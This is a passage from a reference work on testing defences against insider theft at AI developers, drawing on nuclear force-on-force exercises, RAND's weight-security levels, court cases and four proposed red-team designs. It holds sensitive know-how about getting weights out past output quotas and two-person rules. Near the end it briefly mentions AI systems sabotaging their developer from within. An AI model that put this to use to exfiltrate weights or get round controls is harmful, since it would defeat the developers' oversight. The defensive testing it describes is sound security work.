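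Honest employees have setbacks too, and the study has no comparison group to show how often they worry their colleagues. Suppose 2% of them do. A company with 5,000 employees, one of them a thief, would then have about 100 honest employees who had worried their colleagues, and a 39% chance that the thief had done so too. Colleagues' reports of concern are worth having, but somebody has to look into them discreetly and fairly.

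Schouten considers colleagues' unwillingness to report one another a major obstacle, and mentions a survey at a large energy organisation that asked staff what would make them act. A company could test this directly by having a cooperating employee pretend for a month to be bitter and short of money, but it would be deceiving the people whose trust it relies on, and the suspicion might outlast the test. It could more easily test how it handles a report. An employee who knows about the exercise could report an invented concern about a consenting colleague, and the control team could see who receives the report, how long they take to respond and whether they compare it with the computer records.

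### Insiders in nuclear security

Nuclear regulators tell plants what kind of attack to prepare for, known as the design basis threat, so they have had to define insiders precisely. The US regulation 10 CFR 73.1 (eCFR, *Purpose and scope*) includes insiders in two places. It first lists them as helpers in an armed attack from outside. Their help can be passive, such as providing information, active, such as opening doors, disabling alarms or joining in the violence, or both. A separate item reads, in full, "An internal threat".

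That item previously referred to an insider, including an employee in any position. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed the wording in 2007. The new version gives the public less information, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes it as "more flexible in scope".

The IAEA's 2008 guidance, as Schouten quotes it, also separates passive from active insiders and divides the active ones into non-violent and violent. Non-violent active insiders want to avoid being identified or meeting the guards, so they may limit themselves to tampering with records or with safety and security systems. Violent ones may use force whether or not it improves their chances. The US regulation doesn't divide active insiders this way and lists violence as one thing an active helper might do.

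Most of these categories have a counterpart in the tests that banks undergo. The control team acts as a passive insider when it tells the testers which server to attack, and as an active, non-violent insider when it plugs in a device for them. The nuclear terms classify insiders by their actions rather than their motives. In the IAEA guidance, coercion is a motive, so an employee acting under threat could fall into any of the categories.

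Nuclear plants also have something close to a red team exercise, called a force-on-force exercise. Mock attackers with simulated weapons try to reach a "target set", a group of components whose loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, the regular programme began in 1991 and the exercises now take place every three years. A second shift of guards keeps the plant secure while the first fights the mock attackers.

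An NRC background paper from early 2026 describes the steps. Inspectors spend a week touring the site, studying its written defence plan and working through table-top attacks. They give the resulting scenarios to the mock force, which works out the details and rehearses. In the two weeks before the exercises, the operator can object to anything it finds unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The exercises take another week on site. The inspectors grade the defence as effective if it protects the target set and as ineffective if the attackers destroy or disable every component in the set. A third grade covers exercises with problems so serious that nobody can tell whether the defence was effective. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 23 inspections in 2012 included one exercise that ended with the loss of a complete target set.

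The design basis threat includes inside help, but the public record doesn't show whether the mock attackers ever receive it, how much they receive, or whether plants perform worse against attackers who have it. Neither of these two NRC documents mentions an insider, nor does NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The Congressional Research Service describes the mock force as coming from outside the plant. The NRC protects the details of the exercises from disclosure, and the attackers' exact capabilities are in classified documents.

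The preparation nevertheless gives the mock force something like the help of a passive insider. It follows an attack scenario written by people who have toured the plant and read its defence plan, which few real attackers could do. Before September 2001 the resemblance was closer, because the mock force often included the plant's own security officers. The NRC replaced these mixed teams because they were inconsistent, and it now requires a clear separation between attackers and defenders.

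An insider's active help would be easy to stage. The officials who control the exercise could declare an alarm dead or a door unlocked at an agreed time. This would test whether the guards can cope once an insider has acted, but not whether anyone would have caught the insider at the alarm panel. For thefts of nuclear material, catching the insider matters more than the gun battle. Schouten cites research by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who found that insiders had carried out all the known thefts, alone or with outsiders.

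## Why do threat models for weight theft stress recruited and coerced employees?

At an AI developer, as at a nuclear plant, some employees have access to something outsiders badly want. For the developer, this is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why outsiders want them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, for what was then less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

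The weights of leading models already took up terabytes in 2024, so nobody can carry them out in their head the way ten of the American defence thieves carried out their secrets. A thief has to take them out through a computer or on a storage device. Someone who works with the weights every day would be a valuable helper.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attacks by the resources behind them, on an operational capacity scale from OC1 to OC5. Each budget below is an upper limit.

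| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, and also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
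| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match grades OC1 to OC5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attack. RAND is less confident about SL5, which it describes as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND thought no company could reach SL5 yet.

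RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same category, OC3, because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. RAND acknowledges that an insider has much less money and expertise than a syndicate, but an insider such as a senior researcher starts with access that the syndicate lacks.

### Five ways to get inside help

RAND lists 38 ways to attack, of which five come under "human intelligence", meaning that the attacker works on people instead of machines.

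**Bribes and cooperation** cover anyone who helps an adversary for money, as a favour or out of conviction. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. An employee can also be bribed without realising it. For example, an adversary can offer to pay someone to try a new product that is really a way into their computer.

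**Extortion** uses a threat instead of a benefit, and the threat may be against the employee's family. An adversary with no leverage over an employee can create some by persuading them to copy one harmless-looking file and then threatening to report the copying.

**Candidate placement** means training someone to win a sensitive job. It is slow and expensive, but a state doesn't need to train a new agent for each target. Many organisations hire for similar qualities, so the state may already have a suitable agent when it becomes interested in a particular company.

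The other two routes go through the organisation. In **organisational leverage**, an investor might press a company into a partnership that gives the partner access to the company's systems, without the company realising what it has agreed to. In **organisationally approved access**, some or all of the company's leaders know about the arrangement and may be taking money for it. A tester who plays a disloyal employee can't represent either route, because neither requires an employee to act against the company's wishes.

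### How likely the experts thought success was

RAND asked experts how feasible each attack was and combined their answers into scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%.

| Attacker | Bribes and cooperation | Extortion | Candidate placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
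| OC3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| OC4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| OC5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A crime syndicate has a 60% to 80% chance of getting useful help through bribery, while a lone professional hacker has at most a 20% chance. Planting a job candidate is realistic only for states.

These scores estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly brings the attacker closer to stealing the weights, even if much remains to be done. Each score is for the most capable attacker in the grade, facing an average technology company with only basic (SL1) security. The scores account for attackers who could carry out an attack but would find it too risky.

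The scores are also rough. RAND interviewed 32 people, including two specialists in insider threats, and most of those who gave feedback commented on fewer than half of the attacks. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their opinions on human intelligence varied widely. RAND does describe an emerging consensus among them that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort.

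At OC4, bribery scores 4, while tricking employees into giving up their credentials and exploiting an unknown software flaw both score 5. If the scores were the only consideration, a company would do better to worry about its software than about bribery.

The better argument for stressing employees is that a company can repair its software and tighten its logins until hacking becomes slow and expensive, but some people must still work with the weights. RAND warns that spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for gaps in another, such as defence against human intelligence. A determined state that can't steal the weights by technical means will presumably try to recruit or coerce the people who have access.

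This is also why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Suppose a recruiter has a 1% chance of recruiting each employee, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will help is 18% if 20 people have access and 95% if 300 do.

### Helpers who don't know whom they are helping

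A recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can claim to be anybody and to want anything. RAND thinks many people underestimate the danger because they picture the recruiter openly asking them to betray their employer to that service, which an AI researcher may find it hard to imagine doing.

A recruiter can tailor the lie to the employee. If the employee thinks the company is too secretive, the recruiter can pose as someone who wants to make it more transparent. If the employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the recruiter can present a scheme that would supposedly slow it down. The employee might hand over files believing they were going to a journalist or a safety campaigner, and never learn that a state received them.

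A false identity also protects the recruiter. An employee who refuses and reports the approach can describe only the invented person, so the adversary can try someone else at little risk.

Such a helper is hard for the company to recognise. Some of the defence thieves had suffered setbacks at work or told friends what they were doing, but an employee who believes in a good cause may have no grudge or debts and may not think they are working for an enemy. Screening staff for sympathy with a particular country wouldn't find this person either.

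### An employee with a state behind them

RAND's security levels treat insiders differently, so what a test can show depends on the level. SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 includes insiders with little money and expertise, such as a disgruntled employee acting alone.

Suppose a researcher can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying, as RAND recommends at SL3. Acting alone, the researcher has to find a flaw in that software without attracting attention, then find somewhere to send several terabytes. If an intelligence service has recruited or coerced the researcher, its specialists can look for the flaw, build the tool and prepare the destination. The researcher may only have to plug in a cable. RAND mentions a $180 cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a device.

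The intelligence service can also plan for months and choose when to act. An OC4 operation includes experts in human intelligence and physical break-ins as well as hackers, and can use a state's power to intercept communications and give its agents legal cover. RAND defines each grade to include the abilities of those below it, so an attack that combines an insider's access with a state's resources belongs at OC4, or at OC5 if it is among the state's top priorities. RAND estimates that each of the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

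Recruitment alone doesn't move an insider up to OC4, since a criminal gang can bribe people too. But SL3 may not stop an insider working with a gang, because RAND built that level by combining measures against outside criminals with separate measures against insiders. For example, a rule that two employees must approve any transfer of weights may stop a lone insider, but not one whose partners have taken over a colleague's account.

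SL3 is the lowest security level at which RAND calls for tests of insider threats. If an employee cooperating in such a test tries to take the weights alone and fails, the company has some evidence that it has reached SL3, but little evidence about whether the same employee could succeed with an intelligence service's help.

### Ideas are easier to steal than weights

Algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, are also a target, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's scheme to them. These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months.

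The participants in that study rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers of every grade, from OC1 to OC5. In the earlier study, which concerned weights, bribery and extortion scored only 1 for the two lowest grades. The two studies asked about different things, so the gap doesn't show that employees became easier to recruit between 2024 and 2026. An amateur who gets a researcher talking at a conference may come away with a useful idea, but not with terabytes of weights. The newer study also stresses employees who reveal information by accident.

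A company that guards its weights well may therefore still lose much of its knowledge. The known insider cases at AI companies resemble this kind of loss more than weight theft.

### Cases at AI companies

The most fully documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, and that prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The material covered hardware designs and the software Google uses to train large models, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but it did not include weights.

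In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models, and he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026). His lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign state.

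The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found that the trial had produced no sign of state ties among the people Ding worked with in China (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department nevertheless sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

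On the judge's findings, Ding resembles the lone insider of OC3. Even a "feeble" thief went on copying for almost a year.

A newer case at OpenAI may turn out differently. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer there since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to use, on several earlier dates. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026).

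At that point prosecutors had not alleged that any government was involved. Later in October they said that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought his wife and son's tickets home (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). They also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). No court has tested these allegations. By 25 November Alfozan was free on bond, and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

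OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). It made that statement before the reports about Dropbox.

The recording device doesn't show whether a state was behind the engineer. OpenAI called it sophisticated, but any employee could afford it at the price in the Tom's Hardware headline, *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*. If the allegations are true, he was an insider with a government's support, and a test that started from his computer account would have missed much of what he did.

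In 2024 RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. It doesn't attribute either leak to a recruited or coerced employee. These cases therefore include no confirmed example of the most serious threat in RAND's scheme, a state using an employee to steal weights.

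A lack of public cases offers only limited reassurance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, and people in that field may be inclined to suspect espionage, but a company whose weights were stolen by a spy would also have good reasons to keep quiet.

AI companies are acting as though the threat is real. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

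## How could a test represent a recruited or coerced employee at an AI developer?

A testing firm can put someone in the position a recruited or coerced employee would hold, add the help an intelligence service would supply, and test how well the developer's defences work. It can't bribe a researcher or threaten an administrator's family. Designers of such a test have no real case to copy because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights by December 2025. They can use RAND's security levels, which include several kinds of test.

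### What RAND asks testers to do

At SL3, RAND wants an elite, well-funded external team for penetration testing. The developer gives the team the system's design and code, along with employees' credentials to test insider threats. The team can also ask for any other access or information it needs to test other parts of the system. It pays special attention to the software through which people use the weights and to how that software checks who they are.

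RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should work even if all the others fail, so testers attack each one separately, and RAND counts the failure of any layer as a failure of the system's security. For example, if a developer relies on software that blocks requests for the weights and on a limit on how much data can leave the server, testers who can't bypass the software will never reach the limit. The control team therefore has to start them again as if they had bypassed it. A test at SL4 needs at least four starting points for the same reason.

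SL4 adds two exercises that begin at the weights. In the manual exercise, a team starts on the server or in the secure environment that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out, so that the developer can close them. In the automated exercise, which some people call blue-dye testing, software inside the protected area repeatedly tries to copy itself and to contact an internet address. This can run every day, so it could catch a setting that somebody loosened and forgot to restore. The manual team can improvise and try methods that the software's programmers didn't think of. Neither exercise shows how an attacker would reach the server.

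Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, defended such head starts in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Like the leg-ups in bank tests, they make up for the testers' smaller resources. Besides credentials and information, Nevo suggests giving the testers a few "cards" that each let them declare one system beaten, as if they had found a flaw in it that nobody else knew about. The company grants these privileges to represent a more capable attacker, so if the testers succeed, it can't dismiss the result by saying a real attacker would have lacked them.

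This argument covers only privileges that the imitated attacker could plausibly obtain. An SL3 team may ask for an administrator's key just to test the monitoring behind it. If the monitoring fails, the developer has found a weakness, but it hasn't learned that a disgruntled employee acting alone could have got that far. The control team's log should therefore separate access that represents the attacker from access granted only so that the team can test another part of the system.

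Nevo adds that the testers' pay should depend partly on whether they succeed, which matters especially for insiders. Some organisations had told him that their red teams always got in but the defenders always noticed. If nobody rewards the testers for staying hidden, such a record is weak evidence that the defenders would notice an employee who has every reason to hide.

### Four test designs

RAND's measures call for "employee credentials" without specifying whose. A researcher who has agreed to help a foreign state and an administrator acting under threat start with different access and behave differently. The four designs below are original to this reference and combine RAND's testing measures with the routes to inside help that RAND describes. No one has tested them in this form, and the durations are only illustrative.

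| | Recruited researcher | Coerced infrastructure administrator | Placed new hire | Deceived employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | A cooperating researcher, backed by outside testers | A consenting administrator with a script | A tester who joins through normal hiring | Volunteers who agreed months ago to an unannounced approach |
| Starting access | Normal use of the weights through approved software | Control of servers and accounts, but no right to copy weights alone | Whatever a newcomer in that job gets | An ordinary account with no access to the weights |
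| Knowledge | Years of work on the models, plus design documents and code | How the servers, logs and approvals work | Public information and coaching for the interview | Their own job, and a false story about who is asking |
| Time | Three months | Three days | Nine months | Four weeks |
| Tolerance of exposure | Low, because the researcher wants to keep the job | High for the coercer, low for the administrator | Very low, because the agent took years to prepare | The employee sees nothing to hide |
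| Outside support | Specialists who build tools and prepare a destination | Someone who gives orders and can use new access at once | A handler who rarely makes contact | An invented person from a plausible organisation |
| Stopping point | More data has left than the limits allow, or time runs out | A colleague approves or refuses the request, or somebody responds to a report | The newcomer reaches a decoy outside the job, or month nine ends | The employee hands over a harmless marked file or reports the approach |
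| Left untested | Whether a real researcher would agree | Real fear, and whether a frightened person would report | Long service, and a trained agent's skill at lying | A story built around one person's convictions |

The testers try to steal a decoy instead of the real weights. The decoy is a file of random numbers that is as large as the weights and sits behind the same defences. The testers may send it only to a computer that the control team owns. With these precautions, a mistake wastes only some network traffic.

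The developer can run the recruited researcher's test twice. In the first run the researcher works alone, as the kind of insider SL3 should stop. In the second the outside specialists help, and the attack begins to resemble the state-backed operations of OC4. If only the second run succeeds, the developer learns how much the specialists' help mattered. The solo run has to come first because the researcher could otherwise use what they had learned from watching the specialists.

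A tester placed as a new hire first has to get the job. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes people who obtain remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, and who sometimes run "laptop farms" to get into company systems. By applying under an invented identity, the tester can find out whether the developer's checks would catch such applicants. The nine months also leave time for periodic screening, since RAND recommends that people with access to sensitive systems be screened extensively every six months.

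After that, waiting to see whether anyone unmasks the newcomer is probably a poor use of time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider planted agents difficult to detect and rely mainly on compartments, which divide sensitive work so that no one person can see all of it. The control team can measure how well the compartments work by listing what the newcomer can open after 30, 90 and 270 days. The same study recommends compulsory holidays and rotating duties, because irregularities tend to surface when somebody else does the job. To test that, the control team could plant a harmless irregularity in the newcomer's work, send the newcomer on leave and see whether the stand-in reports it.

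Junior posts deserve attention in such a test. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models, cites a news report alleging that an intern sabotaged a company's model training by altering code. The allegation concerned sabotage rather than theft.

RAND comes closest to specifying a test for the deceived employee. At SL3 it recommends training staff to recognise an approach and, preferably, having the security team make approaches of its own to check whether employees report them. The result should give the share of employees who reported, not just whether anyone did. Suppose each employee has a 10% chance of reporting, independently of the others. If the testers approach 20 people, there is an 88% chance that at least one will report it, and the developer may conclude that it would catch a recruiter. But a careful recruiter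 who approaches only one person faces a 10% chance of being reported.

Volunteers will also be more alert than their colleagues, even if they agreed to the test months earlier. The developer could test employees with fake recruitment approaches without asking them first, as companies already do with simulated phishing emails. But a false friendship that lasts for weeks is much more intrusive than an email.

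### What coercion changes

A recruited researcher and a coerced administrator may type the same commands, but the researcher wants the theft to succeed and the administrator would probably be glad if something stopped it. The developer's best chance of preventing a coerced theft is for the administrator to ask for help, and a test that treats coercion like bribery leaves out that possibility.

A recruited employee can wait for a good moment, but someone coercing an employee has a reason to hurry, since every extra day gives the victim time to talk. Delays are therefore more useful against coercion. At SL4, RAND suggests a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code through which people use the weights, so that several colleagues have time to see the change and block it. A patient insider can plan around this delay, but a coercer with a three-day deadline loses a third of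 the available time.

A coerced employee's reluctance is harder to reproduce. A frightened administrator may stall, do half of what the coercer wants, or make a deliberate mistake in the hope that a colleague will notice. Role-players can follow instructions to do these things, so a test can show whether monitoring would pick up a deliberate mistake. Nobody knows how often real victims do any of these things, and role-playing can't show this.

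A recruiter may use small favours to create leverage before making any threat. A test script can follow the same path, with a trivial request in the first week, a slightly improper one in the second and a threat to reveal the improper favour in the third. The control team chooses beforehand the stage at which the administrator makes a report. By repeating the exercise with different stages, the developer can compare how it treats someone who reports an odd request with how it treats someone who reports only after breaking a rule.

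RAND suggests telling employees that the company will "aggressively prosecute" tampering with sensitive files, even when it results from negligence. This may deter a thief, but it also gives an administrator who has done one improper favour a reason to keep quiet when a coercer threatens to reveal it. A developer could roughly estimate the size of this effect without staging anything. It could describe the situation in writing to two randomly chosen groups of employees, add the warning for one group and a promise of lenient treatment for early reports for the other, and ask what they would do. People don't always do what they say they would, but a large difference between the groups would still be useful evidence.

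#### A weekend under threat

Suppose a tester calls an administrator at six on Friday evening and makes the threat in the script. The tester wants the administrator to give a certain account more permissions by eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later.

In one version, the administrator complies. The test then measures whether the change needs a colleague's approval, whether the colleague asks why it is so urgent, and whether anyone notices the new permissions before Monday. In the other, the administrator reports the threat on Saturday morning through the channel the company's training recommends. If that channel is a mailbox that nobody opens until nine on Monday, the company will respond an hour after the deadline. RAND expects a qualified team to be on call around the clock from SL2 onwards. But that team handles security breaches, and a report about a colleague in trouble may never reach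 it.

The developer needs to run the test with an administrator who always complies, to check the approval rule, and again with one who always reports, to check the reporting channel.

Because a quick answer isn't necessarily a good one, the control team should also record whether the person who takes the report believes it, who else hears about it, whether the company limits the administrator's access without alerting the coercer, and whether anyone asks if the family is safe. In RAND's levels, protection for people who handle sensitive material appears only at SL5, although its experts thought extortion by a criminal group at OC3 was likely to work against a company with basic security. A developer that has reached SL4 could therefore have strong security but no plan for an employee whose children are being threatened.

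The threats have to be fictional, and the person who receives them has to know it. The ECB wants banks' contracts with testers to rule out blackmail and the threatening or bribing of employees, and an AI developer has no better justification for using them. Using a consenting role-player avoids the problem. In mnemonic's test, an administrator logged in to a server at the control team's request. This is only a modest precedent, because the administrator just had to do a normal part of the job. Someone playing a coerced employee needs more protection, so the script shouldn't mention real relatives, and the role-player should have a word that ends the exercise immediately.

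The ECB also expects the control team to keep a test from triggering real emergency measures, such as a call to the police. At an AI developer, a member of the control team can answer that call. The exercise then shows whether and how soon staff would involve the police, but not what the police would do. At SL4, RAND says employees should know whom to tell outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. A variant of the script could therefore cast the administrator's manager as the coercer's accomplice, to check whether every reporting route passes through that manager.

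Colleagues may raise the alarm even if the victim doesn't. Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that somebody usually suspects an insider, so what matters is whether they report it. But people had noticed something in only 39% of the American defence cases, which is too few to support "usually". It is also hard to tell from those cases how noticeable a coerced employee's behaviour would be over a single weekend.

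### How many insiders should a test assume?

Whether a defence passes can depend on the number of insiders, as one of RAND's examples shows. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a secure environment that limits how much output can leave it. Each approved researcher might get 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit of, say, 50 accounts.

If a thief needs S gigabytes and controls n accounts, each with a quota of q gigabytes a month, the theft takes S/(n × q) months. RAND notes that some leading models already take up 1 TB (1,000 GB) or more. It also advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, because a compressed or partial copy may still be useful. The table shows both sizes, along with two limits on total output that RAND gives as examples elsewhere.

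| Limit on output | Leaves in a year | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| 1 GB a month, two accounts | 24 GB | 42 years | 4 years |
| 1 GB a month, ten accounts | 120 GB | 8 years | 10 months |
| 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year in total (SL4) | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
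| 1% of the weights a year in total (SL3) | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |

The quota looks safe against one insider, because a copy that takes eight years to steal will be badly out of date. An attacker with 50 accounts could finish in two months, which is all the time the developer would have to notice. A test report that calls the quota "effective" should therefore state how many accounts it assumed, since that figure matters most.

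The limits on total output don't have this weakness, because adding insiders doesn't raise them. They are also much stricter than the quotas. For a 1 TB model, 50 quotas add up to 60 times the 1% a year that RAND uses as an example. To stay within 1%, each account could have only about 17 MB a month. That may be workable, because RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, or roughly 7 MB in 160 working hours.

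Researchers read their output, but they also download charts, and data for other programs to process. Nevo proposes sending out only the numbers behind a chart and drawing it on the researcher's own computer, though he accepts that this would require better infrastructure. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously harm that work and wouldn't stop a thief.

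Nevo doubts that the head of a leading AI company has 50 employees whom he or she could trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Suppose the company does have 50 such employees, and each independently has a 2% chance of being a thief. The probability is then 36% that none of them is a thief, 37% that one is, 19% that two are, and 8% that three or more are. On these assumptions, a test with one or two insiders covers most of the risk, and it is practically impossible that all 50 are thieves.

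A coerced administrator who can take over colleagues' accounts may control all 50 per-account quotas, so the most informative test of the quota is whether one person can use somebody else's. Researchers may also not be recruited independently, since a recruiter who has won over one may ask for an introduction to the next.

The test doesn't have to run for 83 years, because the testers can measure how fast data gets out and calculate how long the full theft would take. Working from one researcher's account, they can try to get 2 GB of the decoy out in a month. If they succeed, the limit doesn't work. The control team can then give them five accounts and see whether anyone notices five researchers using up their quotas in the same week.

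*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit on the data connection out of the area that holds the weights. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted storage devices, so a test of this design has to include the people who handle those devices. RAND's own version of SL5 allows up to 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network, the same amount as the 50 quotas, but adds protection by having several people review every transfer.

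How well a two-person rule works also depends on the number of insiders. The draft standard requires two approvals for critical operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It also repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Suppose 20 people share the duty and an adversary has recruited two of them. If pairs are assigned at random, those two will work together in one out of 190 operations on average, but if they can swap shifts, they can work together whenever they like. A test with one insider would not reveal this weakness, so the control team needs two cooperating employees who try to get on the same shift.

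### Are credentials enough?

A developer without the time or volunteers for such designs may simply give an outside team a researcher's login, which would satisfy RAND's wording on insider threats. But a login is arguably the least important of an insider's advantages. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* lists familiarity with a company's systems alongside legitimate credentials as an insider's starting advantages, and a borrowed account also lacks a real employee's long work history and the trust of colleagues.

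RAND's measures address part of this objection, because a good team with the design documents and the code may soon understand the system better than most employees do. But documents leave out what everybody in the office knows and nobody has written down. Internal testers could supply some of that knowledge. The ECB treats their familiarity with a bank's defences as a complication and recommends adding at least an experienced outside test manager. In an insider test the same familiarity is an advantage, although security staff know the defences much better than the typical researcher does.

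Technical limits work the same way for everyone. An output limit, or a rule that two people must approve a copy, applies regardless of how long the account's owner has worked for the company. If an outside tester with a researcher's login gets 3 GB out in a month despite a 1 GB limit, the limit has failed, and a real researcher could presumably get out at least as much.

A failed attempt by a tester using borrowed credentials is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The tester may have missed a route that any colleague could have pointed out. If an alarm caught the tester, it may have reacted to the unfamiliar behaviour rather than the attempted theft. A developer with a small budget can therefore use borrowed credentials to look for access limits that don't work, but it shouldn't take a failed attempt as proof that its monitoring would catch an employee. Testing that requires cooperating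 staff, and testing the response to coercion requires an administrator who follows a script.

The protection of research ideas needs separate tests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest testing each compartment separately and planting false information to trace leaks. A control team could combine the two by inventing a project name, mentioning it in one compartment, and asking cooperating employees in the others a month later whether they have heard of it. This would measure how far an idea spreads inside the company without asking anyone to pretend to betray it.

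## What insider testing do AI developers and governments require or report?

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of security measures it planned for its more dangerous future models, though it called the plans non-binding. The list is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic planned to work with a range of outside red teams and penetration testers and simulate sophisticated attacks, "including insider threat and software supply chain compromise scenarios". It also planned to plant fake model weights as bait, which could double as the decoy in a test with a cooperating researcher.

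### Which insiders Anthropic's policy covers

Seven months later, in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. ASL-3 was the level of protection in its safety policy that the company was preparing for its next models. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised standard excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders".

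ASL-3 still covered basic insiders, whom the policy defined as people without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process the weights. A researcher who could log in to such a system therefore counted as "sophisticated" and fell outside the standard, even with no hacking skill. The standard also excluded anyone working for a state, whatever their access. It thus left out recruited researchers and coerced administrators, the insiders who matter most in threat models for weight theft.

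The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. One danger that ASL-3 addresses is that a model could help large numbers of people make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic thought those people were more likely to use a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than a stolen model. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they didn't change this risk much. The other danger is that AI systems could sabotage the company from within, which generally requires no theft.

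The point about jailbreaks is reasonable for the harm it covers, but it has little bearing on a state that wants the weights for its own use. A small number of employees also does not guarantee a small risk, since a recruiter needs only one of them.

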